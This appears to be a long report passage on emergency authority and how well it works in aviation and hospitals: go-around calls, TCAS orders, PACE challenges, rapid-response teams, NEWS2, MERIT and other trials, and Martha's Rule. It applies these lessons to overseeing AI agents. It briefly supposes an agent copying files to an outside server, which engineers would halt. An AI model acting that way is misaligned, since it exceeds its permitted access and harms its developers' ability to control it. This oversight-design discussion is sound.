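The airline's training had not made clear that either pilot could call for a go-around. EASA's *Go-Around Callout and Immediate Response* (2010), a bulletin from the European regulator, passed on the FAA's recommendation that either pilot may make the call and that the pilot flying must abandon the approach at once in response. The pilots can discuss the decision once they are climbing. The FAA still referred airlines to this recommendation in its *Aircraft Landing Performance and Runway Excursion Mitigation* (2023).

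Under this rule, regardless of rank, either pilot can stop a landing, but both must be content to continue it. This makes sense when stopping is usually much safer than continuing and a mistaken stop wastes only some fuel and a quarter of an hour.

### When a machine outranks the controller

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, known as TCAS or ACAS, that works independently of controllers on the ground. It exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will come too close. It first issues a traffic advisory, which alerts the pilots to another aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an order to climb, descend or limit the aircraft's vertical movement. When both aircraft have the system, the two systems coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

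The CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, a binding UK rule, requires pilots to immediately follow a resolution advisory from the aircraft's collision avoidance system, even if a controller has told them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 91.123 Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* only permits pilots to deviate from a clearance in response to an advisory. The FAA's *Notification to Air Traffic Control (ATC) of Deviations From ATC Clearances* (1995) wrote that permission into law, though the FAA had allowed such deviations as a policy since the system's early trials.

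The onboard system has better information for this one task. FlightGlobal, citing a safety notice to pilots, reported that a controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. A pilot looking out of the window may also identify the wrong aircraft. EASA has warned crews not to read their manuals as allowing them to disregard the onboard system's order because of what they can see. If one crew obeys the controller while the other obeys the onboard system, they can steer into each other, as two crews did over Überlingen in Germany in 2002.

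The order overrides the controller only briefly. A traffic advisory does not override the controller at all, and an ACAS Bulletin criticised pilots who had ignored controllers' instructions after receiving only one. Pilots who deviate must tell the controller as soon as possible, according to the FAA's *ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation*. The captain remains responsible throughout, because under the CAA's *SERA.3201 General* nothing in the rules of the air relieves the pilot in command of the duty to take whatever action will best avoid a collision.

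Pilots may hesitate even when the rule is clear. According to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, fear of breaking a clearance or of later scrutiny could cancel much of the system's protection. Nuclear operators face a similar worry when they consider departing from their licence. A duty to obey probably helps more than permission to do so, because a pilot who follows the order has less to justify afterwards.

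### Memory items and checklists

Some emergencies leave no time to look anything up. If an airliner loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, the pilots may have less than a minute of clear thinking. They put on their oxygen masks from memory, a step pilots call a memory item, and then turn to the written checklist.

The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) advises airlines to avoid memory items (steps that crews perform from memory) where possible. A procedure that needs them should have fewer than three, and none should involve an "if this, then that" decision. People under stress forget steps and choose the wrong branch, so the airline should provide every step that can wait in writing, on paper or on a screen.

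The FAA also recommends filing emergency procedures by what the crew notices, such as smoke in the cockpit, rather than by the system that may have failed. A crew can then start the procedure before finding the cause, much as nuclear operators can with symptom-based procedures. For most checklists in flight, one pilot reads each item aloud and the other confirms it. The pilot flying should not have to look down for a task the other pilot could do.

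A checklist also needs a clear cue to start it. If pilots are allowed to run one "any time during taxi", they can forget it or rush through it at the end. The FAA prefers to tie the checklist to a definite event, such as reaching a certain distance from the runway.

### Challenging the captain

A captain's final authority is dangerous when the captain is mistaken. In several accidents, junior crew members noticed the danger but failed to get the captain to act. Airlines responded from around 1980 by developing crew resource management, which trains crews to use everyone's knowledge and captains to expect to be challenged.

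Many airlines teach first officers to challenge a captain in graded steps, so that they have options between staying silent and taking control. One version, PACE, stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. If the captain is flying an approach much too fast, the first officer might begin by asking when the captain plans to slow down. If that has no effect, the first officer says that the aircraft is 25 knots too fast. The third step is to tell the captain that the approach is unsafe and they need to go around. The last is to warn of immediate danger and, if necessary, take control.

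Near the ground, pilots may not have time for four steps. The FAA suggests that airlines consider having the monitoring pilot take control when the flying pilot neither responds to two challenges nor corrects the flight path. In its example, the monitoring pilot reports that the aircraft is too high, gets no response to two successive challenges, and says "I have control, going around". The fixed wording prevents a few seconds when both pilots are flying the aircraft or neither is.

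Counting unanswered challenges also means the first officer doesn't have to work out why the captain isn't responding. Whether the captain is distracted, stubborn or having an unnoticed stroke, the first officer takes over the flying without becoming the captain. Each airline has to decide exactly when this is allowed and have pilots practice it, because a rule they have only read about will be hard to use against a senior colleague.

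### How a rapid-response team works

On a traditional ward, a worried nurse calls a junior doctor, who may call a more senior one, who may call the consultant in charge. Each of them can decide to wait. If each passes on a real emergency 80 percent of the time (an invented figure), the chance that a warning gets through three people is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51.

A nurse can call a rapid-response team without going through the chain of command. Liverpool Hospital in Sydney introduced an early version in 1990 to reach patients before their hearts stopped.

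Hospital researchers divide the arrangement into an afferent limb, which detects the problem and calls for help, and an efferent limb, which responds. The afferent limb consists of ward staff, the measurements they take, the criteria for calling and a telephone number or alarm. Staff regularly measure breathing, pulse, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen, and check whether the patient is alert. The frequency of these checks matters as much as the criteria. If a patient begins to deteriorate just after one set of measurements and the next is due in six hours, staff will have no measurements showing the decline until then.

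The makeup of the responding team varies by country. Australian teams usually include an intensive-care doctor. Many American teams are led by a nurse and include a respiratory therapist, a specialist in breathing support. English hospitals often rely on critical care outreach nurses, who also check on patients recently discharged from intensive care. The team brings equipment, starts treatment at the bedside and helps decide whether to move the patient to intensive care. The patient's own consultant normally remains responsible for their care, so calling for help is not a transfer of command like those firefighters make.

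### One abnormal sign or a total score

The simplest criteria need only one abnormal sign. In a typical Australian set, staff call the team if a patient takes fewer than 5 or more than 36 breaths a minute, has a pulse below 40 or above 140, or has a systolic blood pressure (the upper number) below 90. A threatened airway, a sudden loss of alertness or a prolonged seizure also counts. So does serious worry about the patient, even if every measurement is normal.

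Britain's National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which the Royal College of Physicians published in 2017, adds up smaller abnormalities. Each of six measurements scores from 0 to 3 according to how far it is from normal, and a patient receiving extra oxygen scores 2 more, for a maximum of 20. NEWS2 is for patients aged 16 or over who are not pregnant, and it has a second oxygen scale for people whose lung disease makes a lower level normal.

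Take an invented patient two days after bowel surgery who is developing an infection:

| Measurement | 10 p.m. | 2 a.m. | 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 18 (0 points) | 22 (2) | 24 (2) |
| Oxygen level in the blood | 96% (0) | 95% (1) | 96% (0) |
| Extra oxygen | No (0) | No (0) | Yes (2) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 118 (0) | 108 (1) | 102 (1) |
| Pulse | 94 (1) | 104 (1) | 112 (2) |
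| Alertness | Alert (0) | Alert (0) | Alert (0) |
| Temperature | 37.8°C (0) | 38.3°C (1) | 38.4°C (1) |
| **NEWS2 total** | **1** | **6** | **8** |

If the total is 1 to 4, staff must take new measurements at least every four to six hours, and a registered nurse decides whether to do more. At 5 or 6, the nurse must immediately inform the patient's medical team and ask for an urgent assessment by someone skilled in acute illness. Staff must then take measurements at least hourly. At 7 or more, the patient must receive continuous monitoring and an emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills, including someone who can manage a failing airway.

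This patient reaches the urgent threshold at 2 a.m. and the emergency threshold an hour later. No single measurement has crossed the Australian limits, so under those rules only the worry criterion would have justified a call. The 3 a.m. column also shows why extra oxygen adds points. The patient's oxygen level looks better than at 2 a.m., but only because of the treatment.

A total can also understate one severe problem. A patient whose systolic pressure falls to 88 while everything else stays normal scores only 3 on NEWS2. Under the single-sign criteria, staff would call the emergency team immediately. NEWS2 partly corrects for this by requiring an urgent review by the ward's own doctors whenever any one measurement scores 3.

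Rules based on a single sign are easier to remember and need no arithmetic. A total score can pick up a gradual decline and supports several levels of response, but staff have to take a full set of measurements and add them correctly or enter them in software that adds them. With either system, hospitals need people to act on the result.

### Anyone may call

In most rapid-response systems, any staff member may call the team without asking a superior. A student nurse can call an intensive-care doctor against the wishes of the surgeon in charge. Hospitals often tell the responding team to thank the caller even when the patient turns out to be fine, because a caller who is scolded once may wait longer next time.

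The rule also causes false alarms. The responders usually have other patients, so each unnecessary visit takes them away from someone else. Hospitals accept some false alarms because a needless visit normally does less harm than a missed emergency. The rule does not guarantee a call, because staff sometimes recognise that a patient meets the criteria and still wait for their own doctor. Hospital studies have measured this failure to call.

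Martha's Rule in England extends the right to patients and families. It is named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021 after her parents' concerns went unheeded. NHS England, which runs the country's health service, began introducing the rule in 2024 and extended it to every acute hospital in 2025. It has three parts:

- Staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse, and act on the answers in a structured way.
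- Any member of staff can ask a different team for a review if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding.
- Patients, families and carers can request the same review, and the hospital advertises how to do it.

The daily question makes the patient's own opinion part of how the ward detects that a patient is getting worse. Someone who has sat with a patient all day may notice confusion or unusual tiredness before the measurements change, and a parent will know better than a new nurse how a child normally behaves.

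Families can obtain a rapid review by clinicians outside the team treating the patient, but they cannot order a treatment or a transfer to intensive care, and the reviewers may conclude that the original doctors were right. The rule is still a larger step than letting nurses call, because people with no medical training and no place in the hospital's hierarchy can bring in a second team.

### Authority to act and authority to summon

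A more senior pilot cannot board an aircraft in flight, so aviation gives one person on board the authority to act and adds a few narrow rules for when that person is wrong or too slow. Either pilot can call off a landing, a computer's instruction can override an air traffic controller's, and a first officer can take the controls after two unanswered challenges.

A hospital has hundreds of patients and cannot keep an intensive-care doctor beside each of them. It would also be unsafe to let everyone who notices a problem prescribe a drug or open an airway. The hospital therefore authorizes a very large number of people to summon an emergency team and leaves the treatment to that team. This makes it easier for junior staff to speak up, since they only have to say that they are worried, but the patient still has to wait for the team and depends on its judgement.

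If an agent is copying files to an outside server, an AI developer's night-shift engineer has little time and, like a pilot, needs the authority to cut the connection without anyone else's approval. If a model's test results merely look odd, the engineer may be wrong about the cause and would do better to call in specialists, as a nurse does. Halting an agent also takes less skill than treating a patient, so a developer could authorize far more people to halt agents than a hospital could authorize to treat patients.

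## Trials and before-and-after studies of hospital emergency teams

Patients whose hearts stop on an ordinary ward have often shown abnormal signs beforehand, for a median of about six hours (Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon, 2015, *Rapid response systems*). That looks like enough time for a nurse to call a rapid-response team and for the team to prevent the arrest. Of the fields considered here, only medicine has tested its emergency structure in randomised trials. Most of these trials found no clear benefit to patients, although most before-and-after studies found a large one.

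### The MERIT trial

The best-known trial, reported in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005), randomly assigned 12 of 23 Australian public hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team, the usual Australian name for a rapid-response team. The other 11 kept their existing teams, which responded mainly to cardiac arrests. The investigators randomised whole hospitals because nurses trained to call the new team for one patient could hardly be told not to call it for the next.

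They recorded events for two months, spent four months training staff in the 12 hospitals, and then compared the two groups for six months. Staff used the single-sign criteria described in the previous section. The composite main outcome was a cardiac arrest, an unexpected death or an unplanned admission to intensive care.

| Per 1,000 admissions | Usual care | With emergency team |
|---|---|---|
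| Calls to an emergency team | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Composite outcome | 5.86 | 5.31 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| Unplanned intensive-care admissions | 4.68 | 4.19 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 |

Staff in the hospitals with the new teams called for help nearly three times as often as staff in the other hospitals, a difference far too large to be chance. All the patient outcomes were slightly better there, but chance could easily explain each difference.

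The choice of outcome may have hidden some benefit. Unplanned intensive-care admissions made up most of the composite, but such an admission may be what a good team should arrange for a patient who is getting worse. A team that moved more patients to intensive care in time could therefore have made its hospital's score worse.

MERIT's result was also far too imprecise to show whether emergency teams work. After statistical adjustment, it was compatible with anything from about 2.4 fewer events per 1,000 admissions to 1.9 more. Compared with the usual-care rate of 5.86, that is anything from a fall of roughly 40 percent to a rise of about a third.

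### Randomising wards instead of hospitals

A trial published a year earlier had much more encouraging results. An 800-bed hospital in the north of England introduced a nurse-led outreach service to 16 wards in random order over 32 weeks. In the main comparison, of 2,903 patients, the odds of dying in hospital were about half as high with the service as without it. The odds ratio was 0.52, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.32 to 0.85.

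That would be a surprisingly large effect for a small team of nurses. Maharaj and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias for how it chose and concealed the order of the wards, how similar the wards were at the start, and how completely it reported outcomes. They rated MERIT at low risk on every count.

*A mixed methods evaluation of a critical care outreach service* (Jeddian, Hemming and colleagues, 2016) used a similar design at a university hospital in Tehran. Six experienced intensive-care nurses formed the outreach team, and 13 wards began using it in random order. In a stepped-wedge trial like this one, every ward eventually gets the service, and researchers compare wards that have it with those still waiting.

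Among patients admitted before their ward had the service, 4.74 percent died in hospital. Among those admitted afterwards, 3.53 percent did. A simple comparison would have credited the nurses with cutting the odds of death by about a quarter, but the benefit disappeared as the researchers took more into account:

| What the analysis allowed for | Odds ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
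| Nothing | 0.73 | 0.64 to 0.85 |
| Differences between wards | 0.98 | 0.79 to 1.20 |
| Wards and changes over time | 1.21 | 0.83 to 1.76 |
| Wards, time and patients' characteristics | 1.02 | 0.68 to 1.55 |

Most of the apparent benefit disappeared after the first adjustment. The wards did not contribute equally to the two periods, so the mix of patients differed between them. Scheduled surgery, for example, accounted for 27 percent of admissions before the service and 35 percent after it. The final interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and a serious harm, and Jeddian and colleagues said they remained uncertain whether the service helped.

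Interviews after the trial suggested another reason for the result. Some ward nurses thought the outreach team disrupted their routines and added to their work, and some staff felt that hospital managers had never really backed it. The outreach nurses took over a patient's care 1,682 times, and in more than half of those cases the outreach team, not the ward staff, had identified the patient.

In a third stepped-wedge trial, which Haegdorens and colleagues published in 2018, there were 1.0 cardiac arrests per 1,000 admissions with a rapid-response system and 1.3 without. The odds ratio was 0.71, but its confidence interval, 0.33 to 1.52, includes both a decrease and an increase in arrests.

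### A warning score for children

The EPOCH trial tested criteria for calling an emergency team, not the introduction of a new one. It randomly assigned 21 hospitals in seven countries either to use a bedside warning score for children or to continue without one. The hospitals discharged 144,539 children during the trial, which ran from 2011 to 2015.

The score did not reduce deaths. Hospitals that used it had 1.93 deaths per 1,000 discharges and those that did not had 1.56, but after adjustment the odds were practically identical. Children reached intensive care late and already very ill less often in hospitals that used the score, with 0.50 cases per 1,000 patient-days compared with 0.84 in the others, a reduction of about 23 percent after adjustment.

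Late admission was a secondary outcome, and staff who know they are using a new score may change their behaviour in other ways. Still, late admission is closer than the overall death rate to what a warning score is meant to change. One commentator told MD Magazine that there may have been too few deaths to show a difference. About 250 children died among those discharges, and some would have died even with an early warning.

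### The before-and-after studies

In most research on rapid-response teams, a hospital counts cardiac arrests and deaths for a year or two, introduces a team, and counts again.

Chan, Jain and colleagues' *Rapid Response Teams* (2010) combined 18 studies, mostly of this kind, covering nearly 1.3 million admissions. In adults, cardiac arrests outside intensive care fell by 34 percent after hospitals introduced a team, but hospital deaths hardly changed (relative risk 0.96, confidence interval 0.84 to 1.09). In children, arrests fell by 38 percent and deaths by 21 percent, though the fall in deaths did not hold up when the researchers varied their analysis.

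Five years later, Maharaj and colleagues reviewed 29 studies. Arrests among adults were again down by about a third, and deaths were now down by 13 percent. But 25 of the studies came from single hospitals, and their results for adult deaths varied far more than chance would explain. In the few adult studies with stronger designs, including MERIT and the English ward trial, deaths were 9 percent lower and the results were much more consistent. The 9 percent figure is probably the best estimate of the benefit, although it relies partly on the English trial, which the same reviewers had marked down.

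Randomised trials and non-randomised studies have continued to give different results. *Medical Emergency Systems/ Rapid Response Teams for adult in-hospital patients* (Allan, Yeung and colleagues, 2024), a draft review for the international committee that coordinates resuscitation guidelines, identified three randomised trials that reported cardiac arrests: MERIT, the Tehran trial and the 2018 trial. None found a statistically significant reduction in arrests, but 39 of 56 non-randomised studies did. The reviewers suggested that hospitals consider introducing such a system, but called this a weak recommendation based on low-quality evidence.

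*Failure To Rescue*, a review by the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), similarly found low-strength evidence that rapid-response systems may greatly reduce deaths and cardiac arrests. It considered only research with a site in the United States, and found no eligible randomised trial published between January 2018 and June 2023.

### Why the trials and the other studies disagree

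Part of the answer is that hospitals were improving anyway. In MERIT, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths both fell between the first two months and the final six months in the two groups combined. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* (Chen, Flabouris and colleagues, 2009) gives the figures for each hospital. The composite outcome fell in 8 of the 11 hospitals without a new team, but in only 6 of the 12 with one. If any of the eight hospitals that improved without a new team had introduced one that year, a before-and-after study would probably have made the team look successful.

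Two months is a short baseline, so the figures for a single hospital are erratic. One hospital's rate fell from 15.4 events per 1,000 admissions to 5.9 after it introduced a team, and another's rose from 1.6 to 4.7. Chen and colleagues found that the worst-performing hospitals improved most with a team, and suggested that the average result could hide a real benefit for those hospitals. Bad luck in the first two months would produce much the same pattern, because an unusually bad period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The researchers argued that this was unlikely because hospitals without teams mostly showed a different pattern, but those hospitals did show the same pattern for cardiac arrests. The researchers devised the analysis after the trial and called their findings preliminary.

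The trials were also too small, even with hundreds of thousands of patients. Patients in one hospital share its staff and habits, so they provide less information than the same number of patients spread over many hospitals. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of patients by a "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (M − 1) × ICC

Here M is the average number of patients per hospital, and the ICC (intracluster correlation coefficient) measures how alike patients in the same hospital are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Maharaj and colleagues used an ICC of 0.02 for MERIT. For an invented hospital with 10,000 patients, the design effect would be

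1 + 9,999 × 0.02 ≈ 201,

so those patients would tell researchers about as much as 50 unrelated ones. Following another 10,000 patients in the same hospital would add almost nothing. The researchers would need more hospitals. Chen and colleagues calculated that MERIT had only a 25 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent reduction in its main outcome, and would have needed more than 100 hospitals to have an adequate one.

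Contamination could have narrowed the gap between the groups further. By the time of MERIT, Australian doctors and nurses had known about emergency teams for more than a decade, and some staff in the comparison hospitals may already have been calling their cardiac arrest teams early. Staff in those hospitals had called a team before 9 percent of unplanned intensive-care admissions. The investigators tried to limit contamination by not publicising the trial there, and Maharaj and colleagues judged the risk to be low. Contamination may explain some of the missing benefit, but probably not most of it.

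A more persuasive explanation is that the new system was only partly working. MERIT staff had four months to learn it and then made 8.7 calls per 1,000 admissions, about half the average in the adult studies that Maharaj and colleagues reviewed. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes a hospital that prepared for 12 months. Its staff made 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients, 5.6 times the MERIT rate, and fewer of those patients died in the long term.

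Too few calls do not seem to be the whole problem, because hospitals that called their teams more often did not consistently do better. Allan and colleagues found that busier teams prevented more cardiac arrests, but Maharaj and colleagues found no significant relationship between the number of calls and hospital deaths. They also found that it made no difference how long a hospital took to introduce its team or whether the team included a doctor.

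The number of recorded cardiac arrests can also fall without anyone living longer. When a team visits a dying patient, it may recommend an order not to attempt resuscitation. If the patient then dies, staff do not try to restart the heart, and many hospitals would record a death but no cardiac arrest. In the studies that Maharaj and colleagues reviewed, about 10 percent of patients the teams saw received a new order of this kind. Such orders benefit dying patients by sparing them a futile resuscitation, but they do not prevent deaths. They would help explain why Chan and colleagues found a third fewer arrests among adults but almost no change in deaths.

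### When nobody calls

In MERIT, staff had called the emergency team for only 30 percent of the patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care. This may be the trial's most useful figure for anyone designing an emergency structure. The hospitals had just introduced the system, and staff had received four months of training.

Staff called a team far more often when the emergency was obvious. They called one for 95 percent of the patients who met the criteria and had an unexpected cardiac arrest, but for only 8 percent of other unexpected deaths. Few people hesitate to call when a patient has no pulse, but they do hesitate over the fast breathing and low blood pressure that come hours earlier, when a team could do more.

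Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues (2016), in *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team*, found a much lower figure at a Portuguese hospital, where staff had failed to call promptly in 22 percent of 285 cases. The two figures measure different things, because the Portuguese study included only cases in which staff eventually called and left out patients for whom nobody ever did. A company that reviewed only the incidents its staff had reported would underestimate its failures in the same way.

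The failure can lie in detecting an abnormal sign, recording it or acting on it, according to *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems*, a review of how these systems perform at different times of day. Outside intensive care, staff rarely take a full set of measurements more than five times a day, and they often measure breathing inaccurately. Difonzo (2019), in *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, reviewed 31 studies and found that missing measurements were a recurring obstacle and that education and training helped staff recognise patients who were getting worse.

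Nurses sometimes see an abnormal reading and still don't call the emergency team, and taking more measurements would not fix that. One cause is the habit of going through the ward's hierarchy, which can take hours or days, according to a review also titled *Rapid response systems*.

Nurses also worry about being criticised for a needless call or seeming unable to manage their own patients. And staff get used to abnormal readings. On a ward full of people with lung disease, 28 breaths a minute may no longer look alarming, especially if yesterday's patient breathed just as fast and recovered. The *Diurnal variation* review reports that nurses' seniority and experience may affect how often they call and how long they delay, and that a hospital's culture also matters. Measuring how much each cause contributes is harder, because staff may not know, or may not want to say, why they waited.

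Late calls are linked to worse outcomes. *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events* (2009) reanalysed MERIT's data on 741,744 patients and found fewer cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths where a larger share of calls came early. In a Portuguese study, more patients died when staff called late, though the difference was not statistically significant. Neither study randomised the timing of calls. Wards where staff call early may also be better staffed and more careful in other ways, so the link probably overstates the benefit of earlier calls alone.

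### Results from Martha's Rule

Martha's Rule addresses this problem by giving patients, families and staff in England another way to call for help. In its first 18 months, hospitals received 12,301 calls, according to NHS England (2026). About a third (4,047) helped identify an acutely deteriorating patient. The calls led to changes in treatment for 2,310 patients, including 524 moves to a higher level of care that NHS England describes as potentially life-saving.

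Healthcare Management's *Martha's Rule 'already saving lives' in NHS hospitals* reported that relatives, carers or other advocates made 76 percent of the calls in the first two months, and patients themselves made 15 percent.

NHS England's *Martha’s Rule rolled out to all acute hospitals* (2025) reported 4,906 calls to Martha's Rule by June 2025, and its *Over 10,000 calls to Martha’s Rule in first 16 months* (2026) reported 10,119 by the end of that year. Calls rose from about 490 a month to nearly 870, although more hospitals were joining during the second period.

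Hospital staff made some of the calls even though they already had other ways to get help. The Independent's *The ‘life-saving’ impact Martha’s Rule is having in NHS hospitals* (2026) reported that staff had made more than 1,500 of the calls, and that in over 1,000 of these the patient was found to be rapidly getting worse. That is about two in three, compared with roughly 28 percent of the other calls. The higher rate suggests that staff are better at judging who is in danger, but it may also mean that they still wait until they are fairly sure before calling.

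NHS England's figures have no comparison group. Some of the 524 patients would have reached intensive care anyway, perhaps a few hours later, and nobody has counted the patients who deteriorated without a call. Only about one person in three knows the rule exists. England's National Institute for Health and Care Research plans to fund a fuller evaluation of the rule's effects on patients, staffing and resources. So far, the figures show that an extra route for calls helps find patients whom the ordinary route missed or was slow to reach. For every call that identifies acute deterioration, about two do not.

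### Crisis checklists and rare events

Once people have recognised an emergency and gathered, they still have to carry out the right steps. The best evidence on this comes from a simulation trial published in 2013, in which seventeen operating-room teams from three hospitals managed 106 crises, such as massive bleeding or cardiac arrest. Each team had crisis checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory for the rest.

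Teams missed 6 percent of the life-saving steps when they used the checklists and 23 percent when they worked from memory. The risk of missing a step was 72 percent lower with a checklist, after adjusting for the scenario, the hospital, and learning and fatigue. Every team did better with the checklists, and 97 percent of participants said they would want the checklist used if they were the patient.

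This effect is far larger and clearer than any in the trials of emergency teams, partly because the researchers counted steps rather than deaths, and steps are much easier to change. The participants also already knew that they were in a crisis, so the trial did not test whether a surgical team would notice an emergency soon enough or remember to use the checklist in a real one.

Simulation suits the study of rare events particularly well. Hoffman points out in *Crisis Checklists Improve Management of Rarely Occurring Events* that an individual clinician is unlikely to meet these crises often, even though they are common across a large hospital. Waiting for enough real crises would have taken years, but in a simulator the researchers could create 106 and have each team work under both conditions.

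A trial is unlikely to show whether a command structure prevents disasters at frontier AI developers. MERIT's main outcome affected about 6 in every 1,000 admissions, and 23 hospitals were too few to measure a change in it reliably. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and serious control incidents at any one of them should be much rarer than cardiac arrests in a hospital.

A developer could still run randomised simulations, giving shift engineers an emergency checklist in half of a set of invented incidents and recording how many steps they missed and how long they took to reach a safe state. It could also search its monitoring logs for every time its trigger criteria were met, including times when no emergency followed, and work out how often anyone called for help. If the rate was close to MERIT's 30 percent, faster responders would do little good until staff called them more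 often.

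## Operating and drill records from aviation and nuclear power

Airliners record their speed, height and engine settings throughout each flight. An airline can use those recordings to find every approach that should have ended in a go-around, including the ones no pilot reported, and count how many actually ended in one. Hospitals can seldom make the same count, because staff may not have taken measurements from a patient who was getting worse. Real emergencies at nuclear plants are too rare to count this way, so the US regulator relies mostly on drills.

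### How often crews abandon an unstable approach

Between 3.5 and 4 percent of airline approaches are unstable, and crews go around from only about 3 percent of those, according to figures that Blajev and Curtis collected. Taking the higher figure, a million approaches would include

1,000,000 × 0.04 = 40,000 unstable approaches, and
40,000 × 0.03 = 1,200 go-arounds.

The other 38,800 crews break the rule and land.

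More recent US figures are only slightly better. *Improving Pilot Go-Around Decision Making and Outcomes* (2024), a plan from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), an industry-government partnership, gives a go-around rate below 5 percent. For approaches the team classes as "egregious", the rate is 18 percent and has been rising. Crews go around more often from the worst approaches, but they still land from about four in five of them.

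Crews may abandon unstable approaches even less often than these figures indicate. Most airlines require a go-around if an approach misses a single criterion, but their monitoring programmes usually flag only approaches that miss more than one. A shared US database flags only those that miss more than two. The counts therefore leave out many slightly unstable approaches, from which crews are probably even more likely to land.

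Airlines that track their own compliance told Blajev and Curtis, off the record, that it had long been between 3 and 5 percent, but a couple said theirs was close to 100 percent. If that is true, low compliance is not inevitable. Because the airlines are unnamed, outsiders cannot check the figures or copy the method.

### Why pilots continue

To find out why crews land anyway, the project surveyed 2,340 pilots and asked each to recall a recent unstable approach. Some pilots had gone around on at least one unstable approach and landed from another in the past five years. The researchers randomly assigned these pilots to describe either a go-around or a landing, so that differences in the answers would reflect the situation more than the type of pilot.

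| Pilots who had done both | Recalling a go-around | Recalling a landing |
|---|---|---|
| Approach flown in good visual conditions | 73% | 85% |
| Saw the instability as risky or unmanageable (out of 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Felt afterwards that the decision was right (out of 6) | 5.74 | 3.51 |

Most pilots who landed did not think they were in much danger, and fewer than half had discussed going around. They generally described the landing as normal, although many agreed in hindsight that they should have gone around. Each uneventful landing probably makes the rule seem more overcautious the next time.

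Fear of punishment explains little about why pilots land from unstable approaches. Nearly half of the pilots said their company reprimands crews for such landings, and only 3 to 7 percent said it reprimands them for going around. Pilots who had landed rated their own experience as the strongest influence on their decision and company pressure as a very weak one.

A prompt from someone in the cockpit may matter more. Of the pilots who recalled a go-around, 56 percent remembered someone prompting the crew to make one, compared with 13 percent of those who recalled landing. But these events had happened about three years earlier on average, and pilots who went around may remember the prompt better because the crew acted on it.

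Blajev and Curtis concluded that managers were also largely disengaged. They advised airlines to set compliance targets and to follow up on every landing from an unstable approach, without punishing the crew.

Full compliance would carry its own risks. In the example above, it would mean 38,800 more go-arounds. If one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, as pilots reported, that would be 3,880 events. Full compliance would also fail to prevent many accidents. A study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which aircraft leave the runway, found that going around could have prevented 83 percent of them. But just over half of the excursions on landing followed a stable approach that went wrong only at the end.

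The Flight Safety Foundation reports dramatic declines in approach and landing accidents over several decades, though nine fatal ones involved airliners in 2024. Go-around compliance barely changed for much of those decades, so it is a poor measure of how safe flying is, even if more go-arounds from the worst approaches would save lives.

### Collision-avoidance orders

Pilots are much more likely to obey an order from the onboard collision-avoidance system. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) studied this for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*. They used a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace to see what crews did after 1,176 such orders.

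They scored each response in two ways. The strict method checks whether the aircraft has reached the required rate of climb or descent by a fixed time. This can be unfair. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute when the system orders it to descend at the same rate. The standard model gives the pilot five seconds to react, and then expects the vertical speed to change by about 483 feet per minute every second. Eight seconds after the order, a pilot who did exactly that would still be climbing slightly:

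1,500 − 3 × 483 = 51 feet per minute.

The strict method counts this pilot as disobeying. The adjusted method asks only for what the aircraft could have achieved by then.

| Response | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, strict method | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Correct, adjusted method | 55.0% | 53.7% |
| Right direction but too weak, adjusted method | 31.4% | 28.4% |

On the more generous scoring, about 86 percent of crews were at least moving the right way after eight seconds. Crews did worse when the system told them to climb or descend than when it told them to level off or keep their current rate. Correct responses to climb and descend orders never exceeded 33 percent under either method, and under the adjusted method about 5 percent of crews manoeuvred in the opposite direction.

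Crews who followed their orders passed the other aircraft with more vertical distance. There were too few cases in which a poor response left the aircraft much closer together to draw firm statistical conclusions. The study did not investigate why crews failed to comply.

Lack of practice may be one reason. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and about 1,250 initial orders, or roughly one every 7,000 hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year might therefore receive one in a decade. *TCAS RA Survey* found that pilots train for some of the rarer and harder orders, such as climbing through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30 percent of the time.

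In an experiment by Pritchett and Fleming (2013, *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*), pilots fully complied with the collision-avoidance orders in 68 percent of test runs, and the training programme helped. Automating the response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced the share of time that aircraft complied with orders to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Airbus now offers a function that helps crews follow the orders through the autopilot and flight displays.

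Some aircraft could not have received an order. In two weeks of the European data, 0.6 percent of airline flights reported a mode that gives traffic warnings but no orders, probably in most cases because the crew had selected it by mistake. Another 1.4 percent had no working system or had it switched off. An AI developer would also need to check that its automatic stops are switched on, since people may not notice that one is off until it fails to act.

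Pilots comply with collision orders more often than with the go-around rule, possibly because the system tells them exactly what to do, the danger is seconds away, and obeying seldom means giving up the landing. The records cannot show how much each of these factors contributes, but they give a developer some reason to prefer an alarm that tells an engineer to halt a particular agent over one that only reports a crossed threshold.

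### Making an automatic stop affordable

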